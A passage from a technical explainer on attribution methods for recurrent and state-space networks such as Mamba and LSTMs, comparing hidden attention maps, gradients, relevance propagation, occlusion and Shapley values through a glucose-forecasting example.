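| Convolution, activation, recurrence and gate | 62.51 |
| Everything except the activation | 62.41 |
| Everything except the gate | 55.78 |
| Recurrence alone | 53.19 |
| Everything except the convolution | 50.64 |

The convolution and the gate clearly matter, but the activation hardly does. The parts also depend on one another, since adding the gate and activation to the recurrence without the convolution gave a worse result than the recurrence alone.

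These numbers are limited evidence about the map for two reasons. First, the score for the full formula matches the one Zimerman and colleagues report for a method that also weights the maps by gradients, so the score in the table is probably for that combination. For the raw maps, the improvement over the recurrence-only version was much smaller, from 45.09 to 47.28. Second, a heatmap that covers the object looks right to a person, which is evidence only of plausibility. The better argument for the full formula is that $H$ describes the path from the convolution's input to the gated output, while $\alpha$ describes only part of it.

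The same recipe works for other networks built on a gated linear recurrence. Griffin, a language model that also has some ordinary attention layers, uses a recurrence with decay $a_t$ and input gate $i_t$, and its entry is

$$\left( \prod_{k=j+1}^{i} a_k \right) \sqrt{1 - a_j^2}\; i_j$$

with a convolution before it and a gate after it, as in Mamba. RWKV, another recurrent language model, comes closer to a transformer. In the version that Zimerman and colleagues treat, each position has a positive weight that depends on its key and shrinks at a fixed rate with distance, and the layer divides by the sum of the weights. Its rows therefore do sum to one before the gate is applied. RWKV also blends each position with the previous one, much as a short convolution does, and for simplicity the formula ignores this blending in the values.

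### Contribution vectors

The maps so far consist of coefficients, and the counting task showed that a large coefficient can multiply an input of zero. There is also a separate map for every channel, and none of them shows what happens when the block's last layer combines the channels. Pitorro and Treviso address both problems with a method called LATIM. For each pair of positions, it computes the whole vector that position $j$ adds to the block's output at position $i$:

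$$T_i(x_j) = W_o \left( z_i \odot v_{i \leftarrow j} \right), \qquad y_i = \sum_{j \le i} T_i(x_j)$$

Here $v_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the part of the recurrence's output at $i$ that comes from position $j$, with one number per channel. The symbol $\odot$ denotes channel-by-channel multiplication, here with the gate $z_i$, and $W_o$ is the output projection, which mixes the channels. The size of $T_i(x_j)$ is a contribution score. The same kind of vector for a transformer is the product of an attention weight, the value vector and the output projection.

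The convolution makes the split difficult because it adds the contributions of position $j$ and its neighbour before SiLU is applied, and applying SiLU to each contribution separately generally gives a different total. If two positions supply 1 each, the true result is SiLU(2) = 1.76, but SiLU(1) + SiLU(1) is 1.46. If they supply 2 and −2, the true result is 0, but the separate SiLU values add up to 1.52.

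Pitorro and Treviso use an approximation: they apply SiLU to each piece separately and accept that the pieces do not quite add up. They also tried replacing SiLU with polynomial approximations around zero, but the error was larger in every layer. For a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, they report these errors, along with the results of retraining the model with other activations:

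| Activation | Layers 0–16 | Layers 16–32 | Layers 32–48 | Translation quality (COMET) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 83.4 |
| SiLU, with further training | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 83.6 |
| ReLU | 0.35 | 0.83 | 1.07 | 82.8 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 83.3 |

The error appears to be the average difference between the block's real output and the sum of the pieces, not a percentage. It is hard to judge whether 0.57 is large without knowing the typical size of the outputs. Pitorro and Treviso consider the error minimal, partly because the approximate maps matched known word alignments about as well as the exact ones. In the table, the error grows with depth, so there is more reason to doubt a map from a late layer than one from an early layer.

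The variant in the last row is exact because the model has no activation after the convolution, so the pieces add up to the output. Pitorro and Treviso gradually removed the activation while they continued training on about a billion tokens of web text, and then fine-tuned the model for translation. Quality barely changed. Someone designing a forecaster can choose this variant from the start, but removing the activation from a forecaster already in use produces a different model, and the map would explain that model instead of the original.

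SiLU multiplies its argument by a scaling factor. Another way to handle the activation, already contained in the formula $H = W \alpha Z M$, is to hold that factor at its computed value and divide only the argument among the positions. In the example of 2 and −2, the argument is 0 and the factor is 0.5, so the two positions receive 1 and −1, which correctly add up to 0. Apart from biases, the pieces now add up exactly, with no retraining. However, the map leaves out each position's effect on the scaling factor.

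Both approaches use frozen coefficients elsewhere in the computation. LATIM computes the read, write and decay coefficients, the gate and Mamba-2's divisor for the given input, then treats them as constants. Even the variant with zero error is exact only when these values are held fixed.

### From thousands of maps to one picture

Pitorro and Treviso count 1,024 channels in each of the 48 layers of a Mamba model with 370 million parameters. At one map per channel, that makes 49,152 maps, compared with 48 for the original transformer's encoder. Nobody can look at that many, so every published heatmap of such a model uses some reduction, and the choice of reduction can change the heatmap as much as the choice of input.

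**Averaging over channels** is the simplest option. Ali and colleagues average all the channel maps in a layer, keeping the signs. If the breakfast cell is 0.3 in one channel and −0.3 in another, the mean is zero and the cell looks empty, although both channels carry information from that position. Averaging absolute values prevents this but no longer shows whether a position raises or lowers a channel's output. Both methods also weight every channel equally, so a coefficient of 5 in a channel whose input is close to zero brightens the cell even though it has almost no effect on the output.

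Ali and colleagues compared several ways of combining channels on the object-outline test. The mean reached an mIoU of 51.51, the product 50.46, the maximum 48.73 and the minimum 34.71. Discarding up to the lowest 60% of scores before averaging made little difference. The mean is a reasonable default by this measure, but the test cannot detect whether cancellation has hidden a position that the model used.

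**Norms of contribution vectors** avoid the cancellation between channels. If breakfast contributes 0.3 to one output channel and −0.3 to another, the vector's length is 0.42. The norm also includes the effect of the inputs and the output projection, so channels with zero weight in the projection no longer brighten the map. However, the norm does not show cancellation between positions, because it measures each position separately. Suppose the output at noon is 1, made up of 1.5 from one position and −0.5 from another. The norms are 1.5 and 0.5, so the map shows that both positions contribute, but not that their contributions have opposite signs.

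LATIM offers a second score for this situation, which Pitorro and Treviso adapted from ALTI, a method for transformers. It asks how much closer a contribution brings us to the final output:

$$\text{score}_{ij} \propto \max\left(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1 \right)$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values in a vector. In the same example, the first position scores 0.5 before rescaling and the second scores 0. The map now shows what built the output, but the position that worked against it has disappeared. For a glucose forecast that would often be the insulin dose, so a clinician might well prefer the norm, or a map that keeps its signs.

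**Picking one layer** avoids having to combine them. Pitorro and Treviso trained small models to copy a string of characters and drew the maps from the layer where they had seen the copying happen, which was the fourth in Mamba and the third in Mamba-2. For translation, they reported each layer-level method at its best layer. Measured this way, the norms of LATIM's contribution vectors matched word alignments better than the scores that combine all layers, but the hidden attention maps of Ali and colleagues matched them worse than those scores did. This favours the layer-level methods, because the best of up to 48 attempts will usually beat a single one. It also requires a known answer for choosing the layer. Someone who looks through the layers of a glucose forecaster until one shows a bright breakfast cell has chosen the map because it looks plausible. The layer should be chosen using separate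 data or an experiment that shows where the model carries the information.

**Rollout** combines all the layers by multiplication. For a model with $\Lambda$ layers, Ali and colleagues compute

$$R = \left( I + \bar\alpha^{(\Lambda)} \right) \cdots \left( I + \bar\alpha^{(1)} \right)$$

where $\bar\alpha^{(\lambda)}$ is the channel average in layer $\lambda$, and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the skip connection that carries each position past the layer unchanged. In a model that reads the sequence in both directions, they first add the maps of the two directions.

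In a transformer this works well because attention weights are positive and every row sums to one. Each row still sums to one after we average the map with the identity matrix and multiply the averaged maps across layers. The result at any depth is therefore a weighted average over the inputs.

Hidden attention maps have neither property. As an illustration, if all 48 layers of a model had the three-token map above, the first diagonal entry of the product would double with every layer, because that entry of $I + \alpha$ is 2. The third is only 1.1. After 48 layers, the third position's weight on itself would be about 97, and its weight on the first position would be about 14 trillion. The heatmap would show only the first column, even though the third position's coefficient on itself is larger than its coefficient on the first in the single-layer map. This example is extreme. Real layers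 differ from one another, and real models normalise their vectors between blocks, which this multiplication ignores. But in general, without a fixed row sum, a few large entries can dominate the product.

Negative coefficients also complicate rollout. If position 1 has a coefficient of −0.4 in one layer and 0.4 in the next, the two direct paths cancel, which can leave the cell nearly empty. Two negative coefficients along the same path multiply to a positive one. Ali and colleagues tested three ways of handling negative scores in their gradient-weighted method, which combines layers by the same kind of multiplication. Setting the negative scores to zero gave an mIoU of 54.24, compared with 48.71 for keeping them and 48.16 for taking absolute values. Zeroing helped the heatmaps cover the object, but it discards part of what the layers computed.

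Pitorro and Treviso use a version of rollout based on ALTI-Logit, an earlier method for transformers. They convert each layer's contribution vectors into ALTI scores, which are never negative and sum to one in each row. Multiplying these scores across layers preserves both properties and traces how information from each input reached a given layer. They also measure how much each contribution vector in that layer raises or lowers the model's score for the next word. They then multiply the two results and sum over layers to get one signed map for the whole model. This map keeps negative effects on the word's score, but the ALTI scores still drop any position that worked against a layer's output.

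## Gradients, relevance and occlusion for models without an attention form

An LSTM has no hidden attention map, because its inputs pass through a nonlinear function at every step. Its memory follows these equations:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1}), \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the stored contents, $h_t$ is the output, and $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are the forget, input and output gates. Tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. With the gates held at their computed values, the equation for $c_t$ resembles Mamba's recurrence, and the forget gate acts as the decay factor. But the LSTM writes the tanh of a sum that mixes the new reading with the previous output.

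There is no natural way to divide the tanh of a sum among its terms. If the new reading and the previous output contribute 1 each, the result is tanh(2) = 0.96, although either alone would give 0.76. We could credit the reading with 0.76 and the previous output with the remaining 0.20, or the other way round. This choice comes up 36 times between breakfast and noon. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler two-gate relative of the LSTM, has the same problem.

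Maps for these networks therefore have to be built from something other than coefficients. Gradients measure how sensitive an output is to each input, relevance methods divide the output among the inputs by a chosen rule, and occlusion removes an input and reruns the network. All three also work on Mamba. A backward pass from the noon forecast scores every earlier reading and fills one row of the grid. With occlusion, rerunning the network without the breakfast input fills one column with the changes in every later forecast. For a day of 288 readings, the full grid takes 288 backward passes or 288 reruns.

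### Gradients and saturation

To compute a gradient map, we need the trained network, one input series and one chosen output. The network runs forward once, and a backward pass then gives the derivative of the output with respect to every input. By the chain rule, this derivative is a product with one factor per step:

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial h_i}\left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}}\right)\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_j}$$

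In this formula $h$ is everything the network carries forward, including the stored contents in an LSTM. Each factor in the product is a Jacobian, a matrix of how strongly each number in the new state depends on each number in the old one. If the state is a single number and every factor is 0.9, the product is 0.023 after 36 steps and about 0.005 after 50. If every factor is 1.1, it grows to 117 after 50 steps.

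Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out the factor for an LSTM. Once the effects that pass through the weight matrices have died away, they arrive at roughly $o_t(1-\tanh^2(c_t))f_t$ per step. This formula exaggerates the decay, because it applies the output gate and the slope of tanh at every step. In the equations above, the stored contents pass from one step to the next through the forget gate alone. They meet the output gate and the tanh only when the network reads them. Along that route the gradient is

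$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial c_j} \approx o_i\,(1-\tanh^2(c_i)) \prod_{k=j+1}^{i} f_k$$

The product of the forget gates over 36 steps is 0.70 if each gate is 0.99, so the gradient for a breakfast eaten three hours earlier can still be sizeable. The product falls to 0.02 if each gate is 0.9.

The factor $1-\tanh^2(c_i)$ causes a different problem. Suppose a large meal raises the stored contents from 0 to 3. The tanh is then 0.995, close to its maximum, and its slope is only 0.0099. This small slope makes the meal look unimportant in the gradient, even though the tanh would fall to 0 without it. In this state, called saturation, a small change in the input has almost no effect, but removing the input has a large one. A dim cell in a gradient map can therefore mean either that the network no longer stores the input or that the input has saturated the tanh.

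**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the input's value, which adds almost no computation. In a linear layer without a bias, each score is exactly the coefficient times the input, and the scores add up to the output. Saturated inputs still score too low, and the meal in the example would get only 3 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.03. An input of zero always scores zero, so a missed insulin dose cannot appear on the map even if its absence raised the forecast.

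**Integrated gradients** deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over a path from a reference input $\bar x$ to the real one:

$$R_j = (x_j - \bar x_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar x + \alpha(x-\bar x))}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

In the meal example, the average slope between 0 and 3 is 0.332, so the meal scores 3 × 0.332 ≈ 0.995. The scores for all inputs add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the reference. In practice, a sum over perhaps 30 points approximates the integral, and each point needs its own forward and backward pass. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, gradient times input took 0.76 seconds per text and integrated gradients took 22.8 seconds.

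The result depends on the reference. A reference of zero makes sense for carbohydrate, but nobody has a glucose level of zero. If the data are standardised, zero means an average reading. The points along the path are also strange records, with every meal, dose and glucose reading shrunk by the same fraction.

### Saliency that fades with time

Ismail and colleagues tested whether gradient maps (also called saliency maps) highlight signals at known positions. They generated noise series with 100 features and 100 time steps, and planted a block of higher or lower values that determined the correct class. They trained a standard LSTM and a modified one with "input-cell attention", which at each step receives a weighted mixture of all inputs so far. The table gives each network's accuracy and the overlap between its gradient map and the data.

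| Steps with the planted block | LSTM accuracy | LSTM overlap | Modified LSTM accuracy | Modified LSTM overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The overlap measure includes the noise around the block, so even a perfect map would score well below 1. The first row is weak evidence against the map because the standard LSTM was close to guessing, so a map that gives the early block no importance may be accurate. The middle row is stronger evidence because the network must have used the block to reach 98.6% accuracy, and the map still missed it. The measure compares sizes as well as positions, so very small gradients in the right place would also score near zero. However, Ismail and colleagues' example maps for the standard LSTM show importance only in the last few steps.

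The same bias toward late inputs appeared when the data were brain scans. The task was to recognise what a person had been doing in the scanner, and each series ended with a rest period. A network trained on the rest period alone performed at chance, so that period contained no useful information. Yet more than 70% of the standard LSTM's top-ranked inputs came from it.

Deleting the top 10% of inputs on the standard LSTM's own gradient map lowered its accuracy by 2%. Deleting the top 10% on the modified network's map lowered the standard LSTM's accuracy by 6%. The standard LSTM therefore depended more on the top inputs from the modified network's map than on those from its own. Its gradient map was a poor guide to whether the model's output would change if the input changed, which is claim (b).

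The modification gives gradients a direct path to early inputs. But like removing the activation from Mamba, it produces a different network, so the new network's map does not explain a forecaster already in use.

### Dividing relevance at a gate

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output score and divides it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs. At a weighted sum, each term receives a share in proportion to its contribution:

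$$R_j = \sum_s \frac{a_j w_{js}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j's} + \epsilon_s}\,R_s$$

Here $a_j$ is the value arriving from unit $j$, $w_{js}$ is its weight in the sum $s$, and $R_s$ is the relevance to divide. Relevance passes through a tanh unchanged, so none is lost when the tanh saturates, and the meal that raised the contents to 3 receives the full 0.995. Computing the map takes one forward and one backward pass. The scores add up to the output, apart from what biases and the small number $\epsilon_s$ absorb.

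The division becomes unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. If carbohydrate contributes 5 to a sum and insulin contributes −4.9, the total is 0.1. A relevance of 1 then splits into 50 for carbohydrate and −49 for insulin. Setting $\epsilon_s$ to 0.1 halves both scores, but they then add up to 0.5, so half the relevance is lost. People usually inject insulin when they eat, so this cancellation may occur at every meal in a glucose forecasting model.

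A gate adds another complication because it multiplies the signal. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compared four rules for dividing relevance between the two. As an example, suppose the gate is 0.9, the signal is −0.5 and the relevance to divide is 1:

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives |
|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | 0 | 1 |
| In proportion to the values | 2.25 | −1.25 |
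| In proportion to the absolute values | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Half each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Arras and colleagues favour assigning all the relevance to the signal. They argue that a gate controls the flow of information but is not information itself. They also note that the nearest point where the product is zero has a signal of zero and an unchanged gate, so a first-order expansion around that point assigns nothing to the gate. The expansion is exact if the signal's tanh is replaced by a simpler function such as the identity, but only approximate with a tanh.

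With this rule, and with the simplifying assumption that earlier outputs do not feed into what the LSTM writes, the relevance of an old reading has a familiar form:

$$R_j \propto \left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} f_k\right) i_j\,\tanh(W x_j)$$

The relevance of a reading is the product of the decay factors and the value written to the state for that reading, much like an entry of the hidden attention map multiplied by its input. Relevance therefore still fades with distance when the forget gates are below 1, but the stored value has faded too.

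To compare the rules, Arras and colleagues deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 film review sentences. In sentences that the LSTM had classified correctly, they deleted the most relevant words first, and the signal-takes-all rule lowered accuracy about as much as the best alternatives. In misclassified sentences, they deleted the least relevant words first to see whether accuracy would rise. The other three rules performed almost the same as random deletion in both tests. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) also leaves the gates out of the backward pass, and cites earlier evidence that LRP works poorly on LSTMs when the gates are included.

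The rule hides what the gates do. If a reading at 10:30 causes the forget gate to erase the stored information about breakfast, the rule gives the reading no relevance for doing so. Arras and colleagues also designed LSTMs that are easier to explain, including one whose forget gate is fixed at 1 and whose other gates do not receive the current input, but these too are different models. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) modifies the division rules by rescaling the relevance shares to sum to one at each of three layers inside the LSTM cell.

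### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch and colleagues introduced contextual decomposition for LSTMs in 2018. The user chooses a word or phrase, or in our example a stretch of readings. The method runs the network forward and splits every quantity into a part from the chosen inputs and a part from the rest. The tanh and gate functions do not split exactly, so the method replaces them with linear approximations that do. The final state becomes a sum of two vectors, $h_T = \beta_T + \gamma_T$, and the score of the chosen inputs is the part of the output that comes from $\beta_T$.

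When a gate multiplies a signal, the method splits each into parts and multiplies them out. Suppose a gate of 0.9 consists of 0.3 from breakfast, 0.5 from other readings and 0.1 from a bias, and a signal of 0.6 consists of 0.4 from breakfast and 0.2 from other readings. The product is 0.54. Breakfast receives only the terms that involve no other reading, which are (0.3 + 0.1) × 0.4 = 0.16. The remaining 0.38 goes to the rest, including the 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 from other readings' part of the gate and breakfast's part of the signal. A method that assigns all the credit to the signal and none to the gate would give breakfast 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The two figures differ because the methods use different conventions for dividing credit for an interaction, and neither is wrong.

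Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, tested several explanation methods on a task with a known answer. They trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single memory cell, to add two numbers hidden in a longer sequence. The scores from contextual decomposition, signal-takes-all LRP, occlusion and gradient times input correlated almost perfectly with the two numbers, and these methods assigned almost no relevance to the other positions. Because the task is close to linear, passing this test is a minimum requirement for a method and doesn't show how well it would explain a real forecaster.

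Contextual decomposition needs a separate run for each input or phrase. The computation it needs for one output grows with the square of the sequence length, whereas for gradients and LRP it grows in proportion to the length. Its advantage is that it can score a whole phrase, including interactions among its words. But it was built for LSTMs, and Arras and colleagues consider it unclear how to apply it to other recurrent networks.

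### Occlusion and the replacement value

Occlusion reruns the network with one input replaced, which tests claim (b) directly. It works regardless of the network's internal structure. Scoring the 37 readings from 9:00 to noon takes 37 reruns, and each score depends on the replacement value.

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, test explanations of hospital predictions in three ways. They delete an event, replace it with the variable's median in the training data, or replace it with the patient's nearest observed value in time. They prefer the last option because it comes closest to a realistic record.

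Each option has drawbacks for the glucose forecaster. Deleting the 9:00 reading moves everything before it five minutes closer to noon. Replacing it with the median glucose value can create a sudden jump that no sensor would record. Replacing it with the nearest value, the 9:05 reading, keeps the curve smooth, but the two readings are so similar that the forecast will barely change. For carbohydrate, the nearest recorded meal may be last night's dinner, so the test would compare breakfast with dinner instead of with no meal.

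Removing inputs one at a time also misses the effect of redundant inputs. Suppose the person logs breakfast in both a phone app and the insulin pump, and either entry alone is enough to raise the forecast by 40 mg/dL. Deleting one entry changes nothing because the other remains, so occlusion scores both as zero. Removing related inputs together avoids this, provided we know which inputs are related.

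Shapley values handle the duplicate entries better, because they average each input's effect over the orders in which inputs can be added. Whichever breakfast entry comes first raises the forecast by 40, and the second adds nothing, so each receives 20. But 37 readings have about 137 billion subsets, and each would require a run of the network, so practical methods sample a small fraction of them. Most subsets are also unnatural records, the problem that Chen and colleagues studied.

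Bento and colleagues designed TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for recurrent networks, in 2021. According to Yeo and colleagues, it groups time steps to reduce the number of subsets. Grouping loses detail because all the time steps in a group share one score. If the readings from 8:00 to 9:00 are grouped, the map cannot distinguish the readings at breakfast from the others in that hour.

*NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) compared TimeSHAP with integrated gradients on four forecasting datasets. It replaced the highest-ranked time steps with average values and counted how often this changed the forecast clearly more than replacing random or low-ranked steps did. TimeSHAP did better on industrial data (99.1% against 83.8%) and weather (64.8% against 48.5%), while integrated gradients did better on exchange rates (83.8% against 67.6%) and influenza (76.1% against 44.4%). TimeSHAP was faster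 on all four, taking 20 to 159 seconds compared with 52 to 259. The results suggest that the better method depends on the data, but they are preliminary, come from researchers promoting their own method, and were obtained on a pretrained forecaster called MOMENT rather than a recurrent network.

### Benchmarks with planted signals

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) compared gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and sampled Shapley values in a larger study, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They generated 70 datasets, each with 50 features, 50 time steps and a signal at known positions. They reported results only for networks with more than 95% accuracy, which avoids the problem of the early block in their previous study. To remove an input, they replaced it with a new sample from the noise that had generated the series, so the altered series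 still resembled the original data.

For the LSTM, removing the highest-ranked inputs lowered accuracy about as much as removing random ones, whichever method did the ranking. Across all architectures, map quality depended more on the network than on the method. Most methods found the right time steps but not the right features within them. If one feature at a time step was important, the map tended to highlight nearly all the features at that step. In the glucose example, a map might correctly mark 9:00 without showing whether carbohydrate, insulin or glucose mattered.

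The removal test also has limits. Redundant inputs can make a good ranking look no better than a random one. Ismail and colleagues also found that the methods that produced the steepest drops in accuracy usually had the lowest precision (the share of highlighted inputs that contained the signal) and recall (the share of signal-carrying inputs that the map highlighted).

Temporal saliency rescaling scores time steps and features separately. It masks one time step at a time, recomputes the map and records how much the map changes. It then masks individual features, but only at time steps where the change was large, and multiplies the two scores. With plain gradients on a convolutional network, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 for a signal in a fixed position and from 0.225 to 0.335 for a moving one. The improvement is modest, and the method requires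 at least one new map for every time step. *WinTSR* (2024) extends the approach with windows of time steps and tests it on more recent forecasting models.

### Relevance propagation for Mamba

Gradient times input works perfectly on a purely linear model because the scores add up to the output, but on Mamba they do not. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues traced the discrepancy to three parts of the Mamba block and developed MambaLRP, which changes the backward pass at each one.

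The SiLU activation computes $y = x\,\sigma(x)$. Gradient times input gives $x\,\sigma(x) + x^2\sigma'(x)$, which exceeds the output by the second term. For $x = 2$, the output is 1.76, but the score is 2.18. MambaLRP removes the second term by treating $\sigma(x)$ as a constant. Zimerman and colleagues treated the activation the same way in their map.

**The recurrence.** The decay, write and read coefficients all depend on the input, so the gradient includes the effect of changing them. Consider a single step in which the write and read coefficients are both proportional to $x$. The output then grows with $x^3$, and gradient times input gives three times the output. MambaLRP uses frozen coefficients here:

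$$h_t = [\bar A_t]_{\text{const}}\,h_{t-1} + [\bar B_t]_{\text{const}}\,x_t, \qquad y_t = [C_t]_{\text{const}}\,h_t$$

Within the recurrence, relevance now follows the coefficients of the hidden attention map, multiplied by the inputs.

**The gate.** After the recurrence, the block multiplies its output $z_A$ by a gate $z_B$. With the first two changes in place, both factors are linear in the input apart from biases, so their product is quadratic and gradient times input counts it twice. MambaLRP treats half of the product as constant:

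$$y = 0.5\,(z_A z_B) + 0.5\,[z_A z_B]_{\text{const}}$$

Each factor then receives half the relevance. In code, the method treats certain quantities as constants during differentiation and then computes gradient times input as usual. Normalisation layers need a similar change, and biases still absorb some relevance. The method took 0.43 seconds per text in the timing test, compared with 0.76 for ordinary gradient times input.

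Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then left out one rule at a time. They evaluated each version by deleting inputs in order of relevance and tracking the model's score for its predicted class. The number in the table is the area between two curves of this score, one for deleting the least relevant inputs first and one for deleting the most relevant first. A random ranking gives a value close to zero. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and ImageNet contains photographs.

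| Version | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three rules | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the activation rule | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate rule | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Without the recurrence rule | 0.577 | 0.144 |

The recurrence rule matters most by far. Without it, the ranking on ImageNet is hardly better than chance. The activation rule makes little difference, consistent with what Zimerman and colleagues found for the activation in their map. With all three rules, MambaLRP also outscored the other methods in the study, and the researchers have used it to look for long-range dependencies. The scores show that the rules rank inputs better, but not that an input's effect on the coefficients is unimportant. MambaLRP leaves out that effect, although it is part of what the model computes.

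In Mamba, sharing the relevance equally between the gate and the recurrence's output worked better than giving it all to the output, which lowered the scores to 1.577 and 3.592. Arras and colleagues found the opposite for LSTMs. The difference is probably because an LSTM's stored contents pass through a forget gate at every time step, so halving the relevance each time leaves less than a thousandth after ten steps. Mamba's output gate acts once per block, after the recurrence, so the halving does not build up over time. A rule that works for one kind of gate should therefore be tested before it is used on another.

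### Choosing a method

The costs below are for one output, which means one row of a heatmap.

| Model | Question | Method | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Would a small change in this input alter the output? | Gradient | One forward and one backward pass | Saturation hides large effects |
| Any | What accounts for the difference from a reference record? | Integrated gradients | About 30 forward and backward passes | The result depends on the reference |
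| LSTM or GRU | How does the output divide among the inputs? | LRP, signal takes all | One forward and one backward pass | Unstable when contributions cancel; ignores what gates do |
| LSTM | What does a whole phrase or period contribute? | Contextual decomposition | One run per phrase | Interactions follow a convention |
| Any | Would the output change without this input? | Occlusion | One rerun per input | Unnatural records; misses redundant inputs |
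| Any | How should overlapping inputs share the credit? | Sampled Shapley values, TimeSHAP | Many reruns | Unnatural records; grouping hides detail |
| Mamba | How does the output divide among the inputs? | MambaLRP | One forward and one backward pass | Ignores how inputs change the coefficients |

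## Why an exact map can still misstate what an input does

Multiplying a hidden attention map $\alpha$ by the inputs $x$ gives the layer's exact output, $y = \alpha x$, but only for the sequence from which the layer computed $\alpha$. In a selective layer, changing an input also changes the decay, write and read coefficients, and therefore the map. Ali and colleagues point out that $\alpha$ is a function of the input, but then write that its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ "captures how $x_j$ influences $y_i$". That would be true if $\alpha$ stayed the same when $x_j$ changed.

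### A token that erases the others

In the three-token example, where every input is 1, token 2 writes nothing and has a step size of 3. The last row of the map is (0.045, 0, 0.1), and the output at position 3 is 0.145. Suppose we replace one token at a time with a neutral token, which writes nothing ($B = 0$) and has a step size of 0.1, so it leaves the state almost unchanged.

| Token replaced | Its share of the original output, from the map | Output at position 3 after the replacement | Change |
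|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.100 | −0.045 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.919 | +0.774 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.045 | −0.100 |

The map predicts the change exactly for tokens 1 and 3. For token 2 it predicts no change, but the output rises more than sixfold. The original token 2 erased 95% of what token 1 had written, while its neutral replacement erases about 10%. Token 2 therefore has the largest effect of the three, but its column in the map is empty. A contribution score also misses this effect, because token 2 adds a vector of length zero.

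The map is still correct about the 0.145, since token 2 supplied none of it. It shows what the output is made of, but it doesn't show why the output isn't larger. The erasure is visible only in token 1's column, where the entry falls from 1 in the first row to 0.050 in the second. In a real layer the read coefficient also changes from row to row, so a drop like this does not prove that anything was erased.

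In the glucose forecaster, an entry at 10:30 could act like token 2. The noon row would then be dark at both 9:00 and 10:30, and a clinician might conclude that neither entry mattered, even though deleting the 10:30 entry would make breakfast affect the forecast again. Isaac and colleagues use their map to say when the forecaster relied on the past, and they rescale each row so that its weights sum to one. Proportional rescaling changes the last row of the example to 31%, 0% and 69%, or to 89%, 0% and 11% with the neutral token. The middle weight is zero in both cases, and the rescaling also hides the sixfold difference in the output.

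### The full derivative

For a small change in input $k$, and an output at a later position $i$, the derivative within one channel is

$$\frac{dy_i}{dx_k} = \alpha_{ik} + C_i\left(\prod_{m=k+1}^{i}\bar A_m\right)\left(\frac{d\bar A_k}{dx_k}\,h_{k-1} + \frac{d\bar B_k}{dx_k}\,x_k\right)$$

The first term is the map's entry, and it is the only term left when the coefficients are frozen. The other two describe how the input changes the decay and the write coefficient at its own position. If $k = i$, the read coefficient adds another term, $\frac{dC_i}{dx_i}h_i$. The formula leaves out the short convolution before the recurrence, which lets an input affect the coefficients at the next few positions too.

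The decay term contains $h_{k-1}$, the state before input $k$ arrived. An input can therefore have a large effect by changing how much of the earlier inputs the state keeps, even if it writes nothing to the state. The layer also computes its coefficients from all the channels together, so a change in one channel can alter the output of another, even though the map has no entry linking the two.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues arrive at the same extra terms in MambaLRP. They compare the relevance on the two sides of each step of the recurrence and find that the totals differ by

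$$\varepsilon = \nabla_{\theta} f \cdot \left( J_x\, x_t + J_h\, h_{t-1} \right)$$

Here $f$ is the model's output score and $\theta$ denotes the decay, write and read coefficients. The gradient $\nabla_{\theta} f$ measures how strongly the score responds to those coefficients, and the matrices $J_x$ and $J_h$ measure how strongly the coefficients respond to the input and to the stored state. The term with $J_h$ appears because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues rewrite the layer so that the read coefficient depends on the state, which carries a copy of the input. This residual is the effect of the inputs on the coefficients, expressed as relevance. They treat it as an accounting error and remove it by freezing the coefficients. They note that this amounts to treating the selective layer as non-selective near the given input. The method then explains a fixed-coefficient model that matches Mamba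 on this one sequence.

Even with the missing terms restored, the derivative can misestimate the effect of a large change. In the example, the derivative of the output with respect to token 2's step size is −0.045, so lowering the step size from 3 to 0.1 should raise the output by 0.13. The actual rise is 0.774. The derivative is small because once a token has erased nearly everything, a slightly smaller step still erases nearly everything. A saturated tanh has a small slope for the same reason.

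For a single layer, the effect of a full replacement has an exact formula, again leaving out the convolution. With primes for the values after the replacement,

$$y_i' - y_i = C_i\left(\prod_{m=k+1}^{i}\bar A_m\right)\left((\bar A_k' - \bar A_k)\,h_{k-1} + \bar B_k'x_k' - \bar B_k x_k\right)$$

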